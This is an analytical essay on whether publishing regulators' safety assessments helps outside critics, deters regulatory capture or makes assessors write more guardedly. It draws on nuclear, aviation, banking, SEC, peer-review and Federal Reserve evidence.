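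Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had disputed this since 1986, when he reported that copper also corrodes in pure water without oxygen. He, Peter Szakálos and a colleague published further experiments in 2007. SKB paid researchers at Uppsala University to repeat the work, and they did not find the sustained corrosion Hultquist had described. Environmental organisations also took up the issue, with money from the fund that nuclear operators pay into for handling their waste.

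On 23 January 2018, two bodies gave the government different advice. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval because it thought SKB could deal with the remaining uncertainties in later stages of licensing. The Land and Environment Court, after a public hearing lasting several weeks, advised against approval unless SKB produced more evidence that the canisters would last. It listed five uncertainties, including corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting caused by sulphide and embrittlement caused by hydrogen.

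SKB submitted more evidence in 2019. The safety authority stood by its recommendation, and the government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, still with copper canisters. The critics had achieved much more than Tweer, since they gained four more years of examination and the additional evidence from SKB.

The safety authority already knew about the copper dispute and had judged the risk acceptable. The outcome differed because a second institution, with no earlier assessment of its own to defend, heard the same scientists and weighed the uncertainty differently. Inspection could settle who was right in Belgium, but it can't here, because the canisters are meant to last for many thousands of years.

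### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, on Scotland's west coast, had two gas-cooled reactors. Their cores were stacks of graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. The bricks crack with age. In March 2018 EDF Energy, the operator, shut Reactor 3 for inspection and found more cracks than it had expected. It estimated that the whole core had about 370, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. The main concern was that an earthquake might distort a badly cracked core enough to stop the control rods from entering.

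Ian Fairlie, a radiation consultant, and David Toke, an energy policy academic at the University of Aberdeen, argued that the reactors should stay shut. They accepted that a serious accident was unlikely but warned that one could force the evacuation of Glasgow and Edinburgh. ONR replied that it would not permit a restart until it was satisfied the reactors were safe. It let Reactor 4 restart in August 2019 and Reactor 3 a year later, each for a limited period, and published its reasons with the decisions. EDF closed the station in January 2022, earlier than planned.

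The public challenge seems to have changed little. ONR kept Reactor 3 shut for more than two years, but the cracks alone are enough to explain that, and it already had independent graphite specialists to advise it. Fairlie and Toke were also arguing mainly about whether the risk was worth running, which is a fair question for the public but gave a graphite engineer little to check. ONR may have been stricter because it knew that campaigners and journalists were watching, but the published record cannot show whether it was.

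### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the software. In August 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a draft order setting out the changes to the aircraft, along with a preliminary summary of its review, and invited comments. It answered the comments in November, when it lifted the grounding, and kept the main changes as proposed.

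Outside engineers could read the regulator's reasons but not the technical material behind them. In 2019 Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' organisation, had requested Boeing's submissions under freedom of information law so that independent experts could check the redesign. The FAA released thousands of pages but redacted most of the technical content as confidential business information. Flyers Rights sued, arguing among other things that the FAA had promised to be transparent about the review. It lost in the district court and then on appeal in 2023, more than two years after the aircraft had returned to service. The appeal judges held that the FAA's general promises of openness were not an agreement to release Boeing's confidential documents.

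Other outsiders had been more successful. In 2019 the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review its original certification of the aircraft. They reported that October that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, which made it hard for the FAA to understand. This is the clearest example here of outsiders finding what a regulator had missed. The reviewers had access that Flyers Rights never got, and they were looking only because two aircraft had crashed.

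### What useful challenge needs

The successful critics were specialists in the exact point at issue. Half a million signatures did not change FANC's position, but two professors with a theory about hydrogen led it to convene a panel, hold two workshops and get new calculations from the company. Such specialists are scarce. FANC had to look abroad for some of its corrosion experts, and it made sure they had no ties to Electrabel. Specialists also need time to read, which is presumably why the money from the Swedish waste fund mattered.

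Some critics can generate their own data. University chemists could test SKB's assumption without SKB's help because copper and water are cheap. Almost nobody outside the industry can irradiate flaked reactor steel or test flight software, and anyone reading a review of an AI developer's safety case without the underlying test results would have a similar problem. Even invited experts do not see everything. BMUB notes that FANC had found some Electrabel studies of how emergency cooling water would chill the vessel convincing, but that the German side never received the detailed results.

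Critics also need to be heard before the regulator decides. Bogaerts and Macdonald raised their concerns nine months before FANC's decision, when the reactors were shut and FANC could easily ask for more analysis. Once the reactors were running, agreeing with a critic would have meant shutting them again and admitting a mistake. FANC's provisional evaluation of January 2013 is a useful model because it set out the regulator's doubts four months before the restart, though FANC did not present it as a consultation.

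Requiring regulators to reply to critics also helps, but less than one might expect. American agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, as the FAA did, but an agency can easily answer critics who cannot see the evidence. FANC seems to have had no such duty to foreign critics, yet it answered the German commission several times, perhaps because a neighbouring government was asking. The Swedish court had the strongest effect because it could put its disagreement directly to the ministers who would decide.

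In the hydrogen dispute, critics worked mostly from the licensee's documents. The 2012 safety case contained the estimate of hydrogen uptake and the argument about where the largest flaws lay, while the regulator's evaluation mainly recorded its agreement. In Sweden, critics likewise worked mostly from SKB's application. The regulator's documents showed the uncertainties more clearly, such as the missing radiation data and the ninth expert's objections. Critics used both when they could. INRAG (2018), a critique from an international group of nuclear risk specialists, cites the Belgian safety case and FANC's evaluation, both on FANC's own website. Publishing an assessment on its own, as ONR usually does, would therefore probably attract weaker technical criticism than publishing it with the safety case.

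This evidence comes from a few well-known disputes, which are a biased sample. A dispute becomes well known when critics and regulators keep disagreeing, which is most likely when the regulator has already considered the point and rejected it. If an engineer emails a regulator about a wrong figure and the regulator quietly corrects it, nobody writes a report. These cases may therefore understate how often outsiders help, but they may also overstate it, because nobody has counted the published assessments that no competent outsider ever read. A regulator could measure how often outsiders help by logging every technical comment it receives on its assessments and its response.

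## Does publicity make a regulator harder to capture?

A captured regulator has drifted towards serving the companies it regulates, perhaps because it relies on them for information or because they have powerful friends. Outside experts can help a regulator that has made an honest mistake, but a captured regulator's inspectors may know what is wrong with a safety case and accept it anyway. Publication might help even if no outside engineer reads the assessment closely, because doing a company a favour is harder when other people can see it.

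### The argument against secret safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, American officials considered adopting the safety case approach used in the North Sea. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011), a law professor, argues that they should not, largely because British offshore safety cases were secret. Only the company's managers and consultants, the official assigned to the case and sometimes a worker representative could read one in full. The nearest American equivalents, the permits that limit pollution from individual factories, are always public. Steinzor adds that British offshore regulation had nothing like the Government Accountability Office or the inspectors general, who audit American agencies, and that academics and campaigners could hardly take on that role without access to the safety cases.

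She fears that a company and an overstretched regulator will settle in private how much safety is enough. She thinks British standards were already too lenient. HSE's guidance treated a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the most a worker should face and valued a life at £1 million, while the US Environmental Protection Agency was using $8.8 million. Anyone could read that guidance, but they couldn't see how each company had applied it.

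Her strongest evidence that the system was failing comes from HSE itself. Its inspectors examined 100 offshore installations and judged the physical condition of more than half to be poor. In 64% of tests, they found some failure in the ventilation systems that should keep gas and smoke out of the crew's refuge. Companies with accepted safety cases had let vital equipment decay, but a thoroughly captured regulator would be unlikely to have published the results.

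Supporters replied mainly that safety cases work. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), they argue that writing a safety case makes a company think harder about the worst that could happen, and that British regulators then challenge its assumptions. The presidential commission on the spill recommended something similar for the United States. Steinzor criticised this in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*, writing that secret plans "have no place in the American regulatory system". American regulators nevertheless introduced rules that, according to Weaver's *The Role of the Regulator* (2014), mimic many of the British model's principles.

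The accident figures do not settle the argument. In Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*, a speaker from the commission puts the fatality rate in the Gulf of Mexico at five times the North Sea's. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson, likewise finds that North Sea data do not support her claim that industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Steinzor reproduces a drilling trade association's figures for 2007 to 2009, which are mixed. Contractors in European waters reported more injuries that kept people off work, per hour worked, in all three years. But they reported one death, against five in American waters over a similar number of hours. If the two regions had been equally dangerous, a gap at least that unfavourable to America would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Companies supplied the figures voluntarily, and nobody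 audited them.

Even a clear British advantage might have come from better staffing. The Los Angeles Times counted about one inspector for every three installations in Britain and one for every 56 in the United States.

These replies also don't answer the complaint about secrecy. British and Norwegian regulators gave the best defence of secrecy when they told the Transportation Research Board committee that their work depends on trust with the companies. But a country can have safety cases without keeping them secret. Belgium's regulator, for example, published both the safety cases and its evaluations. Steinzor's argument is therefore strongest against the way Britain ran its offshore regime.

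American openness had not prevented capture either. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which regulated drilling in the Gulf. Some of the agency's employees had accepted meals, gifts and sporting trips from companies. After the spill, the Associated Press found that BP's spill response plan discussed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a dead man among the experts to call. Officials would presumably have read the plan themselves if they had expected journalists to read it.

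### When bank orders became public

Steinzor could not show that publicity changes how regulators behave. American bank regulation offers a better test because it moved from secrecy to openness on a known date. When examiners find serious problems at a bank, regulators usually try informal remedies first, such as a memorandum of understanding. If those fail, regulators can issue a formal order requiring the bank, for example, to raise more capital or control its lending better.

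Regulators had been able to issue these orders since 1966, but the public generally did not learn about them. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing them. Of the 768 letters it received, only 57 supported the idea. Banks warned that frightened depositors would withdraw their money, and the proposal stalled. In August 1989 Congress required publication through the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA).

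Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compare regulators' behaviour before and after the law. Their freedom of information requests for the secret orders failed, but the law also required regulators to publish the termination of any order. Each termination document named the bank and gave the date of the original order, so they could identify an order issued secretly in 1987 if it was lifted in 1990. They used these documents to build a sample of commercial banks from 1985 to 1997, with 1,105 banks that received orders and 920 similar banks that did not. For later versions of the paper, they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives.

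The study found that bank regulators issued more orders once the public could see them. In the 2019 draft, a bank was about five times as likely to receive an order after the disclosure law as before it, allowing for its size, capital, bad loans, profits and cash. Regulators also stepped in earlier, when a bank's capital had fallen less and it had fewer bad loans.

They also relied more on figures that anyone could look up. Before the law, a bank with plenty of capital (at the 75th percentile) was almost as likely to receive an order as one with little (at the 25th). Afterwards it was only 0.55 times as likely. Profits showed a similar change. Bad loans also came to matter more. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the 2020 version, a bank with many bad loans was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few before the law, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards.

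The change was larger in counties with higher news circulation. Chicago Booth reports that regulators there became 40% more likely to issue orders and acted 31% faster than during the period of secrecy. The orders also became 46% longer and contained more boilerplate, and readers needed another five and a half years of education to understand them.

Publication also reduced the banks' deposits. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at banks under public orders fell by between 3% and 7% relative to banks under secret ones, depending on the matching method. After a public order, deposits above the insurance limit fell by about 25% and insured deposits by about 15%, relative to similar banks with no order. Local newspapers covered only about one order in ten, and deposits fell much further when they did.

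Banks under public orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but they also failed more often and sooner. In the 2020 version they were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders, and failed nearly nine months earlier. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this partly to depositors withdrawing their money. Closing a bank early can be good if it would have failed anyway, because it has less time to lose other people's money. But some of these banks might have recovered if the regulator had dealt with them in secret.

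### The savings and loan crisis

Congress passed FIRREA because hundreds of savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money for homes, were failing. The law also gave bank regulators more powers and resources and let them impose larger fines. Regulators might therefore have become stricter in the 1990s even if their orders had stayed secret.

Kleymenova and Tomy try to separate the two explanations. Their results are similar when they compare the years before the law only with 1994 to 1998, after the worst of the crisis. The results also hold when they allow for signs of how closely regulators were watching a bank, such as its distance from the nearest field office. In the 2019 draft, they still concede that they cannot completely rule out the effect of extra resources. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the published article, reports that the findings hold after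 further checks on the crisis and on competition from savings and loans.

The newspaper result is Kleymenova and Tomy's best answer to other explanations, because a national crisis or a larger budget would not obviously make regulators stricter in the counties with more newspapers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Observing Enforcement* (2021), they conclude from this result that disclosure played "an incremental role", a suitably modest claim. But they measure circulation by the number of newspapers relative to population, so a small rural county with one weekly paper can score highly, and small rural banks may have had different troubles in these years.

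A change in the law may also explain why regulators paid more attention to capital ratios. In 1991 Congress required them to take specified steps as a bank's capital fell below set levels, so they would have had to pay more attention to capital whether or not their orders were public.

The method used to find the secret orders may also exaggerate the results. An order from January 1986 appears in the termination documents only if it lasted more than three and a half years. Orders in the later period usually took two or three years to resolve. If the secret ones ended as quickly, most of those from 1985 and early 1986 are missing, and the fivefold increase is overstated. A bank that failed before August 1989 probably left no termination document, so survivors are overrepresented among the banks known to have had secret orders. That would make failures under public orders look more frequent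 and faster by comparison. The National Archives orders reduce this problem but come from only two years.

The increase in enforcement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Publicity seems to have contributed, along with a crisis and new laws that also pushed regulators to enforce more.

### The SEC's comment letters

Bank orders penalise problems the regulator has already found. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, does something closer to a safety assessment. Its staff review each listed company's financial reports at least once every three years. If something is unclear or looks wrong, they send a comment letter asking about it, and the company has to reply. In June 2004 the SEC announced that it would publish these exchanges on its website for reports filed after 1 August. Previously, anyone who wanted a letter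 had to request it under freedom of information law.

The effect on companies and investors is fairly clear. *The effect of enforcement transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019) compares the older letters, obtained through information requests, with the public ones. For each review, it measures how strongly the company's share price responded to earnings announcements in the year before and the year after. A stronger response suggests investors find the announcements more informative.

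The response grew by about 10% after public reviews and did not clearly change after private ones, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Companies were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The effects were larger at companies whose big, long-term shareholders watched them closely, which suggests that companies took the SEC's questions more seriously when their owners could read them. All of this could have happened even if SEC staff had done nothing differently.

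This study is less clear about whether the staff worked harder. The public letters were shorter and covered fewer accounting topics, but relatively more supervisors worked on the reviews. Duro and colleagues do not settle whether the shorter letters meant less work or meant that staff had stopped asking trivial questions.

Duke University's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024), Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian's summary of their own study, has better evidence on staff behavior. They used records of when SEC computers opened company reports on the agency's website. After the letters became public, staff opened more reports, opened a larger share of the documents in each, and finished reviews sooner. The increase was greater for companies whose letters were likely to attract attention. Companies with signs of fraud also became more likely to face an investigation after receiving a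 letter.

These records come unusually close to measuring thoroughness directly, although staff can open a document without reading it carefully. The public letters also named the reviewers, which put their reputations at stake, whereas ONR's inspectors are unnamed. But Congress had responded to the Enron accounting scandal in 2002 by requiring more regular reviews and giving the SEC more money, which could also explain why staff opened more documents. Staff paid more attention to conspicuous companies, which fits the idea that publicity mattered but may also mean that they concentrated on the cases outsiders would notice.

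Hutton, Shu and Zheng tested for capture more directly, by checking whether companies with political connections received gentler treatment between 1997 and 2015. They measured those connections by companies' donations to political action committees, which fund American election campaigns. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) reports that companies that donated more were less likely to receive a letter while the letters were private, but more likely to receive one after the letters became public. The SEC also wrote more often to companies that later had to correct their accounts, so it seems to have chosen its targets better.

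Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2022), in *Regulatory transparency and the alignment of private and public enforcement*, attribute the change partly to reduced capture. The favourable treatment of donors does seem to have ended. But donors then became more likely than other companies to receive a letter, which we wouldn't expect, all else being equal, if politics had simply stopped mattering. Donors may have had worse accounts that the SEC had previously ignored. Or staff may have found it safer to question a prominent company than to explain why they had not. Leaver's model predicts a similar bias towards toughness when only mistakes that favour companies become public.

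### A dam above a nuclear plant

A dispute about the Oconee nuclear power station in South Carolina, unlike the banking and accounting cases, involves a regulator with a respectable reason for secrecy. Oconee's three reactors are about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam, and Duke Energy owns both the station and the dam. If the dam failed, the flood could disable the building that houses the station's last line of emergency cooling equipment, and the reactors could begin to melt within hours. A wall about five feet high protected that building, but a 1992 study for Duke had estimated that the water there would be more than twice as deep as the wall was high.

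In August 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally required Duke to explain how Oconee would cope if the dam failed. NRC staff thought the dam had a few chances in 10,000 of failing each year, which is high for an event that could melt three reactors. In June 2010 the NRC confirmed a list of temporary measures that Duke would take while it worked on a permanent solution. But the agency classed the correspondence as security-related and withheld it, so people living near the plant could not find out that the regulator and the company were discussing how long a repair could take.

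In March 2012 the NRC published a report, with many passages redacted, on the danger that dams posed to nuclear plants. That September the report's lead author, NRC engineer Richard Perkins, wrote to the agency's inspector general, alleging that staff had misused security rules to hide information that would embarrass the agency. Days later Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, sent the agency's chairman a long account of the Oconee case, with copies to members of Congress. An unredacted copy of the report soon reached Greenpeace and the press. Over the next two years, freedom of information requests forced the NRC to release much of the correspondence.

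The security reason had some basis. A map would show that the dam stood above the plant, but not that a flood from the dam would probably disable the emergency cooling. That information would be useful to somebody who wanted to cause a nuclear accident, especially before Duke had fixed the problem, and details of how the dam might fail would be even more useful.

But security cannot easily explain the whole pattern. If the NRC feared an attack on the dam, it had a strong reason to get the plant protected quickly, yet it spent years exchanging letters with Duke. Secrecy would also do nothing to stop the dam from failing on its own. Much of what the letters contained, such as who knew what and when, would help a critic of the NRC far more than an attacker. This does not prove that officials meant to hide their delay, though the redactions would have spared the agency embarrassment either way.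 Staff may have blacked out too much because an official can expect more trouble for releasing something dangerous than for withholding something harmless.

The Oconee case is evidence that a regulator can examine a danger thoroughly and still act slowly when there is no public scrutiny. NRC engineers found the weakness and estimated the risk without help from campaigners, but outsiders could have pressed for an earlier deadline. It is hard to say how much their eventual pressure achieved, because the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 had already led the NRC to order every American plant to reassess its flood risk. A regulator could protect the sensitive details and still publish the existence of the problem, the interim measures and the repair deadline. It would also help if someone other than the officials responsible for the case decided what to redact.

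### Acting more often or looking harder

The evidence from banks and the SEC suggests that publicity makes regulators more willing to act and less willing to protect favoured companies. It is harder to tell whether they also examine companies more thoroughly. A bank regulator that starts issuing public orders for problems it used to settle with private memoranda will look stricter, even if its examinations are no more thorough. Kleymenova and Tomy count only formal orders, so they cannot rule this out.

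One test is whether regulators detect trouble that the public figures do not show. In the 2019 draft, banks that failed after the law were more likely to have received an order than banks that failed before it, even allowing for their size, capital and liquidity. This could mean that examiners had become better at finding hidden problems, but the published orders could also have caused some of the failures by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. The SEC's computer records are more persuasive evidence of extra effort, but they track company reports that investors can also read.

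Some of the bank regulators' new interest in public figures was probably healthy. Capital and bad loans are good measures of whether a bank is in trouble, and an official who must justify ignoring them will find it harder to go easy on a friendly bank. Reactors have no such simple public figures, and an inspector who works mainly to satisfy outside readers may neglect to look for what a safety case leaves out. Publicity is therefore a better remedy for favouritism and delay than for superficial examination. It would do more for thoroughness if regulators also published what their inspectors sampled and what they left unexamined.

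## Do assessors write differently when outsiders will read them?

A regulator can become more willing to act while its documents become less useful. For instance, when American bank regulators had to publish their orders, the orders became longer and more formulaic. Defensive writing protects the author from criticism but informs the reader less.

Suppose an inspector discovers that a licensee has tested a backup cooling pump only with clean water, although the water would carry debris after an accident. The inspector could write:

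"The pump has only ever run on clean water, and I doubt it would last an hour with debris in the intake."

Or the inspector could write:

"The licensee may wish to consider further substantiation of pump performance across a wider range of conditions."

The guarded sentence is true, and the inspector could defend it before any committee. But a colleague reading it would not learn what the defect was, how worried the inspector was, or whether the licensee had to act on it.

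Cautious wording sometimes reflects real uncertainty rather than defensiveness. If an inspector does not know whether debris could reach a pump, saying so is both cautious and informative. Researchers therefore cannot identify defensive writing just by counting words like "may" and "could". They also need to know what the author thought. Most studies instead measure something related, such as the quality or tone of a text, or how often people disagree aloud.

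### Trials with journal reviewers

The best experiments come from medical journals, whose reviewers do work much like a safety assessor's.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which the BMJ, a British medical journal, sent 125 papers to two reviewers each. The journal asked one reviewer from each pair, chosen at random, to let the author know their name, while the other stayed anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewer was which then scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on such things as how well the reviewer examined the methods and supported each comment.

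The researchers analysed 113 papers. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups spent a similar amount of time. The clearest difference was that 35% of those who were asked to be named declined to review, against 23% of the others. Named reviewers were also slightly more likely to recommend publication, but this could easily have been chance.

The scores measured a review's content and tone but not its accuracy. For a safety regulator, finding errors matters more than writing a good review. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an earlier trial that tested error detection directly by giving 221 reviewers the same paper. Reviewers whose names would go to the authors found no more of its errors than anonymous reviewers did.

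The BMJ then began routinely giving authors the reviewers' names, and tested what would happen if the public could read the reviews too. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might…*, randomly divided 558 papers into two groups and analysed 471 of them. Reviewers in one group learned that the journal might post their signed review on its website if it accepted the paper. Those in the other group knew that only the author would see their review.

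Editors rated the reviews that might go online 3.40 on average and the others 3.36. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter, and the results ruled out a difference that large in either direction. Reviewers who expected a public audience spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews, 182 minutes against 157. It is unclear from the trial whether they spent the extra time checking the paper or polishing their sentences. For an inspector with a fixed number of days, polishing would leave less time for sampling the safety case.

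The journal approached 1,039 people, and more than half refused to take part. They refused before they knew which group they would be in, so we can't learn how many were put off by publication by comparing the two groups. The trial therefore included only people who were willing to have their reviews published. Reviewers who were more nervous might have written more guardedly, or might have benefited more from being watched.

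Other trials found slightly larger effects. At the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reviews were 5.5% better than unsigned ones, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that the signed reviews were also more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. Courtesy does no harm if the reviewer still points out the faults, but the higher rate of favourable recommendations is a little worrying. A regulator would not want inspectors to approve more safety cases because their names were on the reports.

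There is much less evidence on public reviews than on signed ones. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools the results of earlier studies, found seven randomised trials of open review. Most revealed reviewers' names only to authors or to other reviewers, and reviewers were told that the public would see their reviews online in only one. There is even less evidence on guarded wording. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, cites one study that found no appreciable change in hedging and a small survey that reported bland and cautious reviews.

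### Publishing reviews without names

Unlike the BMJ's reviewers, most ONR inspectors are not named on the published report. A pilot at five Elsevier journals is a closer match. The journals published the reviews of every paper they accepted, and told reviewers so when inviting them, but let each reviewer decide whether to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews of 9,220 submissions from before and during the pilot.

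Bravo and colleagues found that the pilot had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to review, their speed or their recommendations, after allowing for trends before the pilot and at five similar journals that did not take part. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, and the average review took 30.4 days instead of 28.2. But acceptance seems to have been falling before the pilot started, and it also fell at the five other journals. The researchers also used software to score how positive and how subjective each review was, and found only minimal differences.

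The journals were not chosen at random, so the study is weaker than the BMJ trials. The software also measured tone rather than guardedness. My two sentences about the pump would probably get similar scores for politeness, though only one identifies the problem.

Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named, and those who did had made much more favourable recommendations than the rest. Reviewers decided whether to be named after writing their reviews, so the most likely explanation is that people are more willing to sign favourable reviews. This suggests that reviewers mind being identified as critics much more than they mind outsiders reading their criticism. A regulator worried about defensive writing could therefore publish the assessment without the inspector's name, though it would lose some personal accountability.

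### When the Federal Reserve discovered its transcripts

Journal reviewers work alone, but a safety assessment also depends on colleagues arguing with each other. The best evidence on how publicity affects such arguments comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the 19 US Federal Reserve officials who set interest rates, some of whom vote only in rotation.

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had typed up the recordings before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with all new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity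 would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The members had not asked for the change or expected it, which makes it a useful natural experiment. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses it to study disagreement. Formal votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so the paper looks at whether members disagreed with the chairman during the discussion. They disagreed with him less often once they knew that the public would eventually read what they said.

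In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat looked for benefits as well as harm. Prat is the economist whose model predicts that observed experts will conform. The study used software to analyse what members said in the four years before and after the change, and treated two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, mostly without a script.

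In the policy discussion, members spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so the meetings had longer speeches and less conversation. Members also used 45% more numbers.

Publicity may not explain all of this. The economy changed over those years, which affected what members talked about. After 1993 staff also began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have cut some short interjections, which would make the discussion look less lively than it was.

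Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less of a reputation to rely on, so publicity should affect them more. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession, would not change the difference between the two groups.

Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, newer members increased their use of numbers in the economic discussion by an extra 48% of the earlier average. They also covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, however, their statements fell by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%, relative to the same colleagues. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan.

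The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it looks. As a check, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had changed. They found almost no significant effects, as they had hoped. But the estimated increase in newer members' use of numbers was 47.5%, almost as big as the estimate for the real change, though too imprecise to distinguish from chance. They think it was noise, which is plausible. A member can also quote more figures to look diligent without understanding the economy any better.

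The evidence on dissent is also shaky. Hansen and colleagues' measure shows no clear change for the committee as a whole, only a difference between newer and older members. That difference was not statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent instead, or when they sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. The fall in questions and short exchanges seems better supported to me than the fall in disagreement.

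Hansen and colleagues weighed the good effects against the bad by measuring whether the topics a member raised predicted what the others, including Greenspan, talked about later. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers conclude that the benefits of preparation were at least as great as the harm from conformity. I am not sure this follows, because a newcomer who raises only safe subjects, which others were likely to discuss anyway, would also appear influential. The researchers also caution that their results do not show that interest rate decisions improved.

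### Commissioners who must meet in public

Many American agencies are run by a group of commissioners. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires these agencies to announce any meeting of a quorum at least seven days ahead and, with some exceptions, to let the public attend (Bull 2014, *Government in the Sunshine Act*). The Federal Reserve's committee faces much less exposure, since the public must wait five years to read what its members said.

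The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on how they work, found in the 1980s that the open-meetings law was discouraging commissioners from exchanging views with each other. This weakened them relative to their own staff and chairman, who could still talk privately. Congress had expected officials to get used to open meetings, but ACUS found they had not.

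The public also complained that agencies closed meetings on technical grounds and that the discussion at open ones was often too thin to follow (ACUS, *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, 1984). In 1984, ACUS recommended letting commissioners hold preliminary discussions in private if they considered the matter in public before acting. A special committee was still asking Congress for a pilot programme in 1995 (ACUS, 2014).

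Officials also found ways around the law. Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* describes commissioners meeting one-on-one in rotation, which avoids a quorum but takes far longer than talking together. Some people blame the commissioners and say they should get used to deliberating in public.

The most relevant agency is probably the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which rules on disputes over workplace safety citations. It has three members, so a phone call or email between two of them about a case can count as a meeting. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this sidelines commissioners while staff do more to settle the wording of opinions. If so, a law meant to make decisions more open has shifted them towards people the public knows less about.

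Officials can still debate seriously in open meetings. A former employee of the Federal Communications Commission, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, remembers commissioners debating one decision about computer services for four and a half hours and questioning staff closely. The chairman at the time loved debate, which may matter more than the open-meetings law does.

Most of this evidence is testimony from lawyers and officials, some of whom found the law a nuisance. None of them measured deliberation before and after 1976. But their complaints resemble what happened at the Federal Reserve, where members also spoke less freely to each other once they had an audience.

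### How a safety assessor's position differs

| Setting | What outsiders get | When they get it | Is the author named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ trial, 2010 | A finished review | When the paper appears | Yes |
| Elsevier pilot | A finished review | When the paper appears | Only if the reviewer agrees |
| Federal Reserve | A transcript of the debate | After five years | Yes |
| Sunshine Act | The debate itself | Immediately | Yes |
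| ONR assessment | A finished report | Sometimes on the day of the decision | Usually not |

An ONR inspector's position is closest to that of the Elsevier reviewers, who hardly changed their behaviour. But there are some important differences.

Journals print peer reviews more or less as the reviewers wrote them, but an inspector writes for an institution, where other people may check the text before it goes out. A manager or lawyer worried about complaints can make a report blander even if the inspector was willing to be blunt. The peer review studies could not detect this effect because the journals had no reason to soften the reviews.

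However, an institution can make vague writing harder. ONR's colour ratings commit the inspector to a verdict even when the text describes the problem gently. A template could also require the inspector to state each defect, why it matters and what the licensee must do, none of which my guarded sentence about the pump states.

Inspectors may also already write cautiously, because they know that somebody can request their report under freedom of information law and that an inquiry would probably read the whole file after a serious accident. If so, publication would change their writing less than if they had expected complete privacy.

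But inquiries and ordinary readers create different incentives. An inquiry reads the file after something has gone wrong, and is most critical of an inspector who noticed a defect but did not record it clearly. When an assessment is published straight away, the most likely complaint is from a licensee who thinks the inspector has exaggerated. Expecting an inquiry should make inspectors franker, while expecting immediate publication may make them more guarded. Because accidents are much rarer than complaints from licensees, I expect immediate publication to have the stronger effect from day to day.

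### Final reports and working papers

The evidence is more consistent if we separate finished documents from the discussions that lead to them. The peer review studies found that publishing finished documents made little difference. The Federal Reserve and Sunshine Act evidence is about people who were still deciding, and publicity seems to have done more harm there.

An institution's public statements can differ a lot from its internal debates. Gorodnichenko, an economist who has studied the Federal Reserve's transcripts, notes that its official statements typically sound unanimous although its internal debates rarely are. Someone who read only the statements would miss most of the disagreement, even though it could affect the decision.

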